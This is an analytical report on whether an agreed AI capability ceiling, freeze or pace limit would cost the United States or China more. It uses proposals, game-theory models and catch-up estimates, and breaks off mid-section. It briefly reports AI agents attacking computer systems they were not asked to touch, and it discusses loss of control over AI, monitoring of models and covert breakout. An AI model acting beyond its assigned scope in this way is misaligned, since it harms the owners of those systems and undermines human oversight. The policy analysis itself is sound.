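# Asymmetric costs of an AI capability ceiling for the United States and China

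## What an AI capability ceiling is and who has proposed one

An AI capability ceiling is an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may become. Researchers and company heads in the United States proposed several such limits in 2025 and 2026. Most would eventually need China's consent, because the two countries are home to most of the leading developers. Even a limit with identical terms for both countries could require one to give up more than the other. American companies build the strongest models and have more computing power, while observers usually see China's strengths as manufacturing and the widespread use of AI. A country already at the limit would give up something different from a country some months behind, and it isn't obvious which would give up more.

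Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train a model and then to run it. Running a trained model is called "inference". Diffusion is the spread of AI use through a country's firms, public services and households, and it usually trails well behind the frontier. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The proposals below treat it as a future development and mainly aim to delay it.

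A capability ceiling sets a level that no party may exceed, but parties below it may advance until they reach it. A freeze stops all parties where they are, which preserves the gap between them at signing. A pace limit restricts how fast capability may grow but sets no maximum. In 2026 it is usually called "pacing the frontier", though people use the phrase loosely and sometimes include a full pause.

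Capability has no agreed unit, so each proposal has to use a proxy: the amount of computation used in training, a score for predicting text, or time. Much of the argument about these plans is over how well the proxy tracks capability.

### A treaty on training compute

The most detailed draft dates from November 2025 and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that thinks building superintelligence with present methods would likely cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty led by the United States and China. They want both countries in it because, if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

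Their draft measures training compute in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations in a training run. It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, a trillion trillion operations. A developer needs approval and is monitored for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and needs no approval below 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, according to the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, so the limit is low enough that nobody could lawfully train either model again from scratch.

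A fixed compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP after *t* years would match a run of 3^*t* × 10^24 FLOP at today's efficiency, and developers could again legally train a model as capable as R1 in about fifteen months. The draft therefore also forbids the research that yields such algorithms. It would also require anyone holding a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor.

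This is a ceiling because the same threshold applies to everybody, but in practice it would be almost a freeze. Large training runs would be illegal and the research would stop, so neither country could advance much, though each would keep the models it had already trained above the threshold. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues list as one of its drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but this is less obvious than it sounds, because American companies would keep running the stronger models they already own.

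### The calls of 2026

In 2025, pressure for limits came largely from outside the AI companies. More than 50,000 people signed an open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked for something milder in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that the count soon reached 1,224 and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

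The letter's only request is that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz rightly reads this as a call to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. One reason the signatories gave is that each company and each country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, telling the labs in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately.

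That same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to touch. He said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan includes outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with China as far as verification allows. He thinks the United States can do this without losing its lead.

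In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that has just trained a new frontier model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. He suggests a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The rule sets no maximum level of capability, so models can keep improving as long as companies observe the wait. It restricts only the model's use in research on stronger AI, and would not by itself stop a company from selling the model to customers from the first day. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep export controls on China while working with its government. Washington had begun to set up a hotline with Beijing for AI incidents.

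The rule may slow AI progress only slightly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests it in a forecasting model of how AI speeds up AI research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but the reason for the short delay depends less on them. Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants a complete stop, compared the offer to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

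*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers several options for American regulators. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving any frontier model, including those that companies keep for internal use. To enforce it, the government could make companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Each company's limit would be the capability of its models when the pause began, and existing models would stay in service. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until less restrictive rules are ready, such as a requirement that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The pause as written would apply only to American companies, but the group expects it to slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to copy from and weaker algorithms to steal. The group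 also considers its options promising for an international agreement.

The same group, the AI Futures Project, also has a much larger plan for both countries. Its *AI 2040* is a scenario, offered as a recommendation, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario's "Plan A" is mainly a pace limit. A verified deal prohibits sudden leaps driven by automated research, so that progress continues at roughly its historic speed. Developers would publish what goes on in frontier training centres, while data centres that serve customers stay private. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that if the deal collapsed, the rival could use kill switches to destroy compute built under it. Plan A would also let several companies in several countries reach comparable levels of capability. The follower is meant to catch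 up under this design, which is a large concession for the leader that a waiting period alone does not include.

### A ceiling that moves

OpenAI proposed a ceiling on 30 November 2026, the day the press reported Amodei's waiting period. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Development would continue below the current limit, and OpenAI still considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

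Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. They did say that the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, because a ceiling without a level cannot bind anyone, but a level could later be set using the monitoring criterion.

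The yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had put forward a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so a ceiling on capability becomes a floor under perplexity.

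Developers take this measurement after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, but he objected to basing a limit on it. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

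OpenAI's own figures support the complaint that perplexity misses some progress. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity although almost three years of progress separate them. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much the measure misses, using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Among models of equal perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that held generally, a hard cap on perplexity could at best cut the speed of progress by about half. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold for the leading labs' closed models, especially once a cap had pushed those labs to work on everything except perplexity.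 Still, the estimate suggests that a perplexity ceiling would act more like a pace limit, as a compute threshold would without MIRI's ban on research.

### What would stay legal

None of these plans would switch off the AI that most people use now. A ceiling on superintelligence would be above the level of the systems already used in offices and hospitals. The rules mostly govern training stronger models or using them in AI research, and owners could keep running the models they have. Even the MIRI draft, the strictest of the plans, allows this and explicitly exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *AI progress and recommendations*. It says AI at around present levels "should diffuse everywhere" with little added regulation, and treats superintelligence as a separate problem.

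Scher and colleagues caution that the rules would have to cover inference too once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, or that could automate a large part of AI research. They wrote that in 2025, and by September 2026 Amodei was saying that AI's role in building its next generation was the main cause of faster progress. A treaty signed now might therefore have to restrict some work inside AI companies that the MIRI draft did not, though hospitals and factories would probably notice little change.

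A country under a ceiling would keep today's AI and whatever it could still make of it, but would forgo what stronger models might have brought. One claim is that the United States, as the leader, would lose more because it would give up further progress in its strongest field, and competition would move to manufacturing and wide use of AI, where China is said to be better placed. The opposing claim is that China would lose more because it would be agreeing to stay second, giving up its chance to overtake the United States while American companies kept the better models and most of the compute.

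## Three ways to count what a country loses

People who disagree about whether the United States or China would lose more are often measuring different things. A country's absolute loss is what it forgoes under a limit, regardless of what its rival forgoes. Its relative loss is how much the limit weakens its position against that rival. A third measure compares the country's situation under the limit with the no-deal baseline, which is the outcome it expects without an agreement, including the risks of a race.

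An invented example shows how far these counts can diverge. Suppose a ceiling would deprive the United States of 10 units of benefit and China of 4. The United States loses more in absolute terms, and its position against China worsens by 6. But suppose also that American leaders put the expected harm to their country from an unrestrained race at 12, while Chinese leaders, who worry less, put the harm to theirs at 1. Compared with what each expects without a deal, the same ceiling leaves the United States 2 units better off and China 3 worse off.

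Even relative cost depends on how it is measured. If the United States started with 100 units of benefit from AI and China with 30, the ceiling would leave them with 90 and 26. China would gain ground as measured by the difference, which falls from 70 to 64, but lose ground as measured by the ratio, which rises from about 3.3 to about 3.5.

### Caring about the rival's share

Scholars of international relations argued about this in the 1980s and 1990s. They mostly wrote about gains, but their reasoning also applies to losses. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that a state looks mainly at its own payoff, and they were fairly hopeful about cooperation. Realists started from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their promises. One realist, Kenneth Waltz, wrote in 1979 that insecure states that could both gain from cooperating must ask "Who will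 gain more?", because a state that gets twice as much as its partner may use the surplus to damage or destroy the other.

Grieco (1988) turned this into a general claim in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they need not want to get ahead of others but always fear that others will get ahead of them. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V),

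where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap. A state with k = 0 cares only about its own payoff. At k = 1, a gap of one unit in the partner's favour hurts as much as losing one unit outright. Grieco expected k to be above zero even between allies. He cited studies suggesting that Europe's first attempt at monetary union broke down in the 1970s because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much.

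With the invented costs of 10 and 4, the formula gives

United States: −10 − k(−4 + 10) = −10 − 6k

China: −4 − k(−10 + 4) = −4 + 6k

The United States loses at any k, and loses more the more it cares about position. For China, concern about position offsets the loss. Once its k exceeds 2/3, China favors the cap even though the cap only harms it, because the cap harms the United States more. An American official who believed that China thought this way would have good reason to distrust its support for a cap.

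Adding a safety benefit of 12 for each country raises American utility to 2 − 6k and Chinese utility to 8 + 6k. Both countries are better off in absolute terms and China accepts at any k, but the United States accepts only if its own k is below 1/3. The safety benefit raises both payoffs equally, so the gap between them stays at 6. A government that cared only about position would therefore ignore the benefit, however large the disaster avoided. It is hard to believe that any government would do this when its own country might be destroyed, so the formula probably fails at very high values of k.

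Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that the formula does not always match Grieco's prose. Suppose a state expects 25 from a deal and its partner 60. Grieco's prose implies that the state will refuse, because the partner gains more. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts. Lieshout counted this against the formula. For a ceiling, though, the formula seems more realistic than the prose, since it allows a government to give up some relative position for a large enough benefit.

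### Two rivals, and a lead that one could use

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter most when there are only two states, because any ground one gains is ground the other loses. When there are many, a state that does slightly worse than its partner may still do better than everyone else. In the example, suppose the United States divides its concern about position equally between China and a third country that does exactly as well from the ceiling as the United States. The average gap falls from 6 to 3, and the United States accepts at any k below 2/3. However, this depends on the third country sharing the burden. An outsider that enjoyed the safety benefit of 12 and gave up nothing would come out 10 ahead of the United States, which would accept only if k were below 1/4.

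In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a published exchange by Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on them. Mosher (2003) later argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that the result depended on two inaccurate assumptions. These disputes were about what happens as the number of states grows, but an agreement between the two leading AI powers is close to the case that Snidal himself considered the hardest.

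In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Robert Powell (1991) traced states' concern about position to the constraints they face, rather than to a fixed taste for being ahead. The most important constraint is whether a state can turn its gains into force. If war would bring more losses than gains, a government can let its rival profit more from a deal. But if the rival could use the extra profit to attack, even a government that cares only about its own country's welfare has to watch the gap. Grieco called Powell's model constructive, but said that it left out other important reasons for caring about relative gains.

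For AI, k depends partly on whether advanced AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, which nobody has settled. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear it could, either by finding and destroying the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defences impenetrable. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could thwart such attempts, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, neither country could disarm the other and k should be fairly small, but if he is wrong, k could be large enough to prevent most deals. The paper adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

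Powell's reasoning also implies that k varies with the kind of capability. A gap in hospital software is less worrying than a gap in the ability to break into computer networks, and a ceiling on superintelligence would mainly affect the more dangerous kind. Even Grieco's institutionalist opponents would expect relative gains to matter here. Charles Lipson, for example, thought states were sensitive to them only in security relationships. Grieco said institutionalists who wanted to prove their theory superior should test it on military dealings between East and West, and an AI treaty between the United States and China would come close to that test.

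A ceiling could also lower k. If it prevented the development of systems that might disarm a rival, a country could do less with whatever lead remained, and its rival would have less reason to fear the gap. A k that describes the present rivalry therefore shouldn't be used to judge a treaty meant to change that rivalry. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, the political scientist Steven Miller (2024) draws on a later article by Powell to make the general point that both camps treated a state's worry about relative gains as a cause, when it is largely an effect of how secure the state feels.

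Miller goes further and says that all gains worth fighting over are relative, because a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. That is true of a lead in AI, which only one country can hold at a time, but not of safety from a runaway AI, since neither country can have a larger share of it. His remark about the prisoner's dilemma is more troubling. In this model, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later. Miller points out that this fails if one player can eliminate the other, because there is no next round. A country that expected superintelligence to bring permanent dominance would have little reason to fear punishment for cheating.

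### What each country expects without a deal

Lieshout's more basic objection was that Grieco neglected the status quo. A state should judge a deal against what will happen if it refuses. It may hate that an ally will profit far more from an alliance, and still join if the alliance saves it from certain destruction.

The safety benefit of 12 in the example is really a belief about what happens without a deal. Suppose a disaster caused by the race would cost each country 60. A benefit of 12 then corresponds to a 20 percent chance of disaster that the ceiling removes. If Washington thinks the chance is 10 percent, the benefit is only 6 and the United States is 4 worse off before anyone considers China's position. If it thinks the chance is 30 percent, the benefit is 18 and Washington accepts at any k below 4/3. In general the United States accepts if the probability of disaster, p, satisfies

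60p > 10 + 6k.

That requires a chance of about 17 percent if the United States ignores position, and about 27 percent if its k is 1. China needs about 7 percent if it ignores position, and accepts at any level of danger once its k is above 2/3. Experts disagree about the danger by far more than the ten percentage points between 17 and 7, so their disagreement could easily matter more than the unequal costs.

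*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a game between a leader and a follower, each of which can race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth less, depending on the size of the winner's advantage. If superintelligence is uncontrolled, both states lose C. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome also depends on the capability gap and on how uncertain the states are about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

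In a simplified calculation with their numbers, a follower is sure to win if it races and sure to lose if it pauses. Racing gives it 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C, where C is how bad losing control is if winning is worth 1. In a winner-takes-all contest, a safe loss is worth 0, so the follower races unless C is above about 5.7. If the winner's advantage is only 0.7, the loser still gets 0.3 and the threshold falls to about 3.7. A leader so far ahead that it would win even after pausing gets 1 by pausing, and racing only adds risk.

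In the full model, both states pause if C is high enough. If C is too low, both race, most readily when they are nearly level. In another range, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. In the remaining case, the leader wants to pause but the follower doesn't, because the follower sees a small chance to overtake. The follower then has more to lose from a pause than the leader, although the absolute costs in the example suggest the opposite. This result depends on the leader still being likely to win after the pause. If a ceiling stayed in place while the follower caught up, the leader would give up its win as well, and its cost would be higher than the model implies.

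*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models an AI pause as a game in which the mutual gain also comes from shared danger. The pause lowers catastrophe risk and development costs, and each country keeps its share of strategic control.

Disaster is only one part of the baseline. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of an unrestrained race: being overtaken, war, and loss of control over AI. A leader confident of winning doesn't expect to be overtaken, so it sees a ceiling as a large loss. A leader that expects thieves to copy its models would give up much less, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Suppose 8 of the 10 units the United States would give up come from having models that China lacks. If Washington puts the chance of theft at three in four, those 8 are worth only 2 to it, and its loss falls from 10 to 4. China's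 loss rises above 4, because a ceiling would also deprive it of the models it expected to steal. China then loses more than the United States, even if nobody assumes a catastrophe. Better security at American AI companies would therefore increase what the United States loses under a ceiling.

### When the losses arrive

Countries may lose the same amount at different times. Economists compare such losses by discounting them. At a discount rate of r, a loss of x that arrives t years from now counts as x/(1 + r)^t today.

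Suppose that under a ceiling the United States loses 10 a year for three years, after which Chinese companies would have caught up anyway, and China loses 4 a year for fifteen years, because its factories and offices would have adopted stronger models slowly. Without discounting, the United States loses 30 and China 60. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the losses are about 29 and 44, so China still loses more. At 20 percent they are about 25 and 22, so the United States loses more. Twenty percent would be high for a public investment, but a government that doubted the treaty would last, or was thinking of the next election, might in effect use a rate like that. Lieshout doubted that states apply a single constant rate.

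A high discount rate also shrinks the safety benefit. A benefit of 12 that arrives in five years is worth about 10.4 today at 3 percent and 4.8 at 20 percent. If the immediate American cost is 10 and k is zero, Washington accepts the ceiling at 3 percent but refuses it at 20 percent.

The length of the ceiling matters for the same reason. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) observes that most proposals for a limit envision an end to it, because broad restrictions would forgo potential benefits of AI. A temporary ceiling mostly postpones those benefits. Delaying a permanent stream of benefits by ten years reduces its present value by about 18 percent at a 2 percent discount rate and about 39 percent at 5 percent. Under a permanent ceiling, a country loses all the benefits that lay above it. Finke assumes that unrestricted AI would raise economic growth substantially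 and for a long time. If so, the losses would accumulate, and a country that expected to apply AI widely could find a long ceiling much worse than a short one. The United States also has a lead to lose, but Finke puts it at around seven months, and an advantage that short is worth most at the beginning.

### Companies and countries

A company's loss differs from its country's. Suppose a ceiling costs an American AI company 6 units of profit because it can no longer charge extra for a stronger model. If 4 of those would have come from American customers, those customers keep the money. The country loses the other 2, which foreigners would have paid, plus whatever Americans would have gained from the stronger model beyond its price. Foreign shareholders would also bear part of the company's loss. But investors' exposure to AI could spread the damage well beyond the AI companies.

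Company accounts also leave out things that matter to a government. A developer earns little from the military position its models give its country, and it would not pay for most of the harm if people lost control of AI. Where developers publish their models for free, as several Chinese companies do, most of the benefit goes to users, so lost company profits would understate the national loss. Comparing the two countries by the revenue of their AI companies would therefore be misleading.

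Companies can still affect what a government does. Finke expects those with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to satisfy whatever condition would loosen a limit, regardless of its purpose. If they expected a limit to expire on a fixed date, they could use the time before then to prepare for faster development. A ceiling that benefited the United States as a whole could face strong opposition from the few American companies that would bear most of the losses.

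## Ceilings that let the follower catch up and freezes that keep the gap

Whether the United States would keep its lead under a limit depends largely on the kind of limit. Suppose the best American models score 100 on some agreed capability scale, the best Chinese models score 94, and both countries gain one point a month. China then reaches each capability level six months after the United States. A freeze would hold the scores at 100 and 94 for as long as it lasted. Under a ceiling of 106, American developers would have to stop after six months, and Chinese developers would draw level with them six months later. A pace limit that halved both speeds would keep the gap at six points but double China's lag to twelve months, because China would take twice as long to gain those points.

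A higher ceiling would keep the United States ahead for longer, 18 months at 112 compared with 12 months at 106. A ceiling below the current American level of 100 would preserve at least part of the lead, because most current proposals let owners keep the models they already have. With a ceiling of 97, American companies would go on using their 100-point models while China would have to stop at 97. At 94 or below, the ceiling would work exactly like a freeze, as the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty nearly does. A ceiling brings the two countries level only if it is at or above the leader's present position, or if the leader has to switch off its best models.

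Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, as a long freeze would. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the AI Futures Project's Plan A lets China catch up, a concession he thinks would attract China but is also the plan's main political weakness. If both are right, the United States would want a freeze and China would want a ceiling that lets it catch up, and each would be most likely to refuse the form the other wants.

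### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The example assumes that Chinese developers would keep gaining a point a month after the Americans stopped, but they probably wouldn't, because some of their progress comes from the Americans. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates a backward-looking gap (how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier). Published figures are usually backward-looking, such as the six to nine months that Dan Wang gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. A limit makes the forward-looking gap more important. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) suggests asking what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. The answer depends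 on how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much it gets from American models, smuggled chips and espionage.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned this idea into a formula. In the simplest version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, to its capability each month. Spillover, meaning knowledge that passes from the leader to the follower, adds a share δ of whatever gap G remains, since there is less to learn from a leader who is barely ahead. Once the leader halts, the gap therefore shrinks each month by

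a + δG.

Starting from a gap of G₀, it reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of spillover to own research at the moment the leader halts.

A follower six months behind can take twelve months to catch up after the leader halts, because spillover shrinks as the gap closes. Suppose the follower's own research adds 1 point a month and spillover adds 3.9. It moves at 4.9 points a month, the same speed as the leader, so a six-month lag is a gap of 29.4 points, and δ is 3.9/29.4, or about 0.133. When the leader halts, the follower at first continues at 4.9 points a month. After six months, about 9 points remain, spillover has fallen to 1.2 points a month, and the follower is moving at less than half its original speed. It has to cover the last stretch almost entirely by its own research. Catching up takes ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months. A follower whose own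 research added 4.9 points a month would have needed only six.

The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption, however. Gan took both it and the lag from Lifland and colleagues, who judged that the American lead was about four to eight months and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then worked out how much spillover would make the two figures consistent. In the full version of the model, where research accelerates as compute grows and AI gets better at research, the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month through spillover, which supplies 81 percent of its initial progress. Nobody has measured this share, and it is sensitive to the inputs. In the simpler version, with the catch-up time kept at twelve months, it is 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag.

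The 81 percent looks too high for China, because a follower that depends so heavily on spillover must have very weak research of its own. The generic follower in Gan's calibration does research at 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same capability, as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Wang puts American compute at roughly seven times China's, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at about nine times. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a ninth of the compute should give a third of the speed. In Gan's variants with stronger followers, the follower catches up in 9.1 months at 27 percent of the leader's speed and in 7.6 months at 42 percent, so China would need eight or nine months. This estimate is rough because it assumes that Chinese labs would devote the same share of their compute to research as American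 labs and use it equally well.

Spillover can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying innovations and training on a rival's outputs mainly help a lab with little compute catch up, and that the lab has a chance to overtake only if it develops better methods faster than the rival. So a follower could catch up under a ceiling and fall behind again once the ceiling was lifted. A temporary ceiling could therefore harm the leader much less than a permanent one.

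A higher ceiling delays the halt but, in Gan's model, hardly changes how long the leader stays ahead afterwards. The model covers progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. If the leader stopped at any point in that period, the follower would need at least 9.9 months to catch up. The capability gap varies far more, because progress accelerates. A six-month lag covers about 6 percent of the capability scale at the start of the period, while the leader's final six months cover about 70 percent. For the same lag in months, a freeze signed near the end could therefore preserve a gap more than ten times as large as a freeze signed at the start. If China expected to remain the follower, it would have good reason to want a freeze early or not at all.

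### Slowing down without stopping

The effect of a pace limit like Amodei's on the gap depends on whose progress slows. If both countries halve their total speed, the gap in capability stays the same but the lag doubles, so the American lead would look larger when measured in months. American companies would have each new capability to themselves for twice as long, though they would get new capabilities half as often.

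Halving both speeds would be hard, since a treaty that restricted Chinese training runs would not stop Chinese developers from learning from more advanced systems. Suppose that in the numerical example only the leader slows, from 4.9 points a month to 2.45. The gap then shrinks from 29 points to about 11, where spillover has dropped to 1.45 points a month and both countries advance at 2.45. The lag falls from six months to four and a half, and the time the follower would need to catch a halted leader falls from twelve months to less than seven. The leader stays ahead because it still moves faster than the follower could through its own research alone, but its safety margin is much smaller.

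A single speed limit for both countries could produce the same result. If the leader were gaining 5 points a month and the follower 4, a limit of 4.5 would slow only the leader. A limit of 3 would slow both to the same pace, and the gap between them would stay constant.

Gan finds that the leader could keep its lead while using only about 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The figure is this low because Gan assumes that the follower's research is very weak. The leader has to match the compute that the follower uses for research, so by the same formula, a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute would raise the minimum to about 5.6 percent.

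Gan also simulated two rules that bind only the leader while the follower races. One limits the monthly risk of catastrophe. The other lets companies use only models that have reached a certain age for AI research, which resembles Amodei's waiting period. With the follower left out, these rules reduce the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent, respectively. With the follower included, they raise the global probability from 80 percent to 97 and 87 percent. They slow the leader most near the end of the period, so a less careful follower nearly catches up when the systems are most dangerous. A rule that spreads the delay more evenly, by limiting capability research to 5 percent of compute and giving 25 percent to safety, lowers the global probability to 41 percent. Gan calls the inputs illustrative, so the ranking of the rules is more reliable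 than the percentages. Still, a leader that slowed down alone in the wrong way could lose most of its lead and also be less safe.

### Why a freeze becomes harder to keep

A freeze preserves the gap only if it stops everything that adds capability. Gan assumes that both countries stop their own research and stop adopting methods that would make their models stronger. If Chinese companies could keep copying existing American models, the freeze would become a ceiling at the leader's present level. Lifland and colleagues note that even under the pause they propose, engineers could keep making models cheaper to run, and companies could generate training data and save it for later.

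Limiting compute alone would leave even more room for progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to reduce such innovation dramatically. Under such a freeze, both countries would keep improving their algorithms and the gap between them would change. It might widen if American researchers found more improvements and kept them secret, or close if their methods leaked.

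Even a complete freeze gives a country less protection as time passes. A breakout is a secret advance by one party while the other keeps to the limit. In Gan's model, companies and governments keep installing chips during the freeze, and total compute doubles every six months. The later a secret program starts, the more compute it has, and the sooner it reaches the leader's frozen position:

| Months since the freeze began | Months a secret program needs to catch up |
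|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

If inspectors need ten months to discover a breakout, the leader can still restart in time when the breakout begins on the first day of the freeze, but when it begins a year later, the follower has already overtaken the leader by the time it is discovered. The visible gap is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of the leader's safety. Research speed quadruples over the 24 months, but the catch-up time falls by only about half because the follower makes most of its early progress by copying, which in the model does not depend on its compute. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, its catch-up time would fall by 72 percent.

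Inspection gets more expensive as the window shrinks, because inspectors have to look harder to catch a cheater in less time. In the baseline game, where the two countries have equal stakes, each gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping to the freeze, 3.2 from a successful breakout, and 1.0 if it is caught in time and an open race follows. Breaking out stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. At Gan's assumed inspection cost, keeping the chance that high costs more than the freeze is worth once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. At half that cost the freeze could last until month 31.8, and at double the cost neither country would sign it.

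Nobody knows what inspection would cost, so these dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more convincing, and it implies that a long freeze would need either inspections that became stricter over time or a limit on new compute. If compute doubled every three months, the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A 32 percent chance of detection is also a low standard, because a country that broke the freeze would succeed about two times in three. Governments that believed a breakout could be decisive would surely want better odds, and would have to pay for stricter inspections earlier.

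Plan A's kill switches for new compute address this problem directly. 80,000 Hours also reports the plan's argument that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That argument is less reassuring during a full freeze, when the open projects aren't advancing. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the danger that compute left unused under an agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement dissolved.

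### How each form divides the benefit

Gan's baseline gives the two countries equal shares of control in a race, which seems unlikely if one starts with better models and more compute. The illustration below uses Gan's formulas but gives the leader 0.7 of the control and the follower 0.3, so its results are not Gan's. It assumes that a freeze keeps those shares and a ceiling makes them equal.

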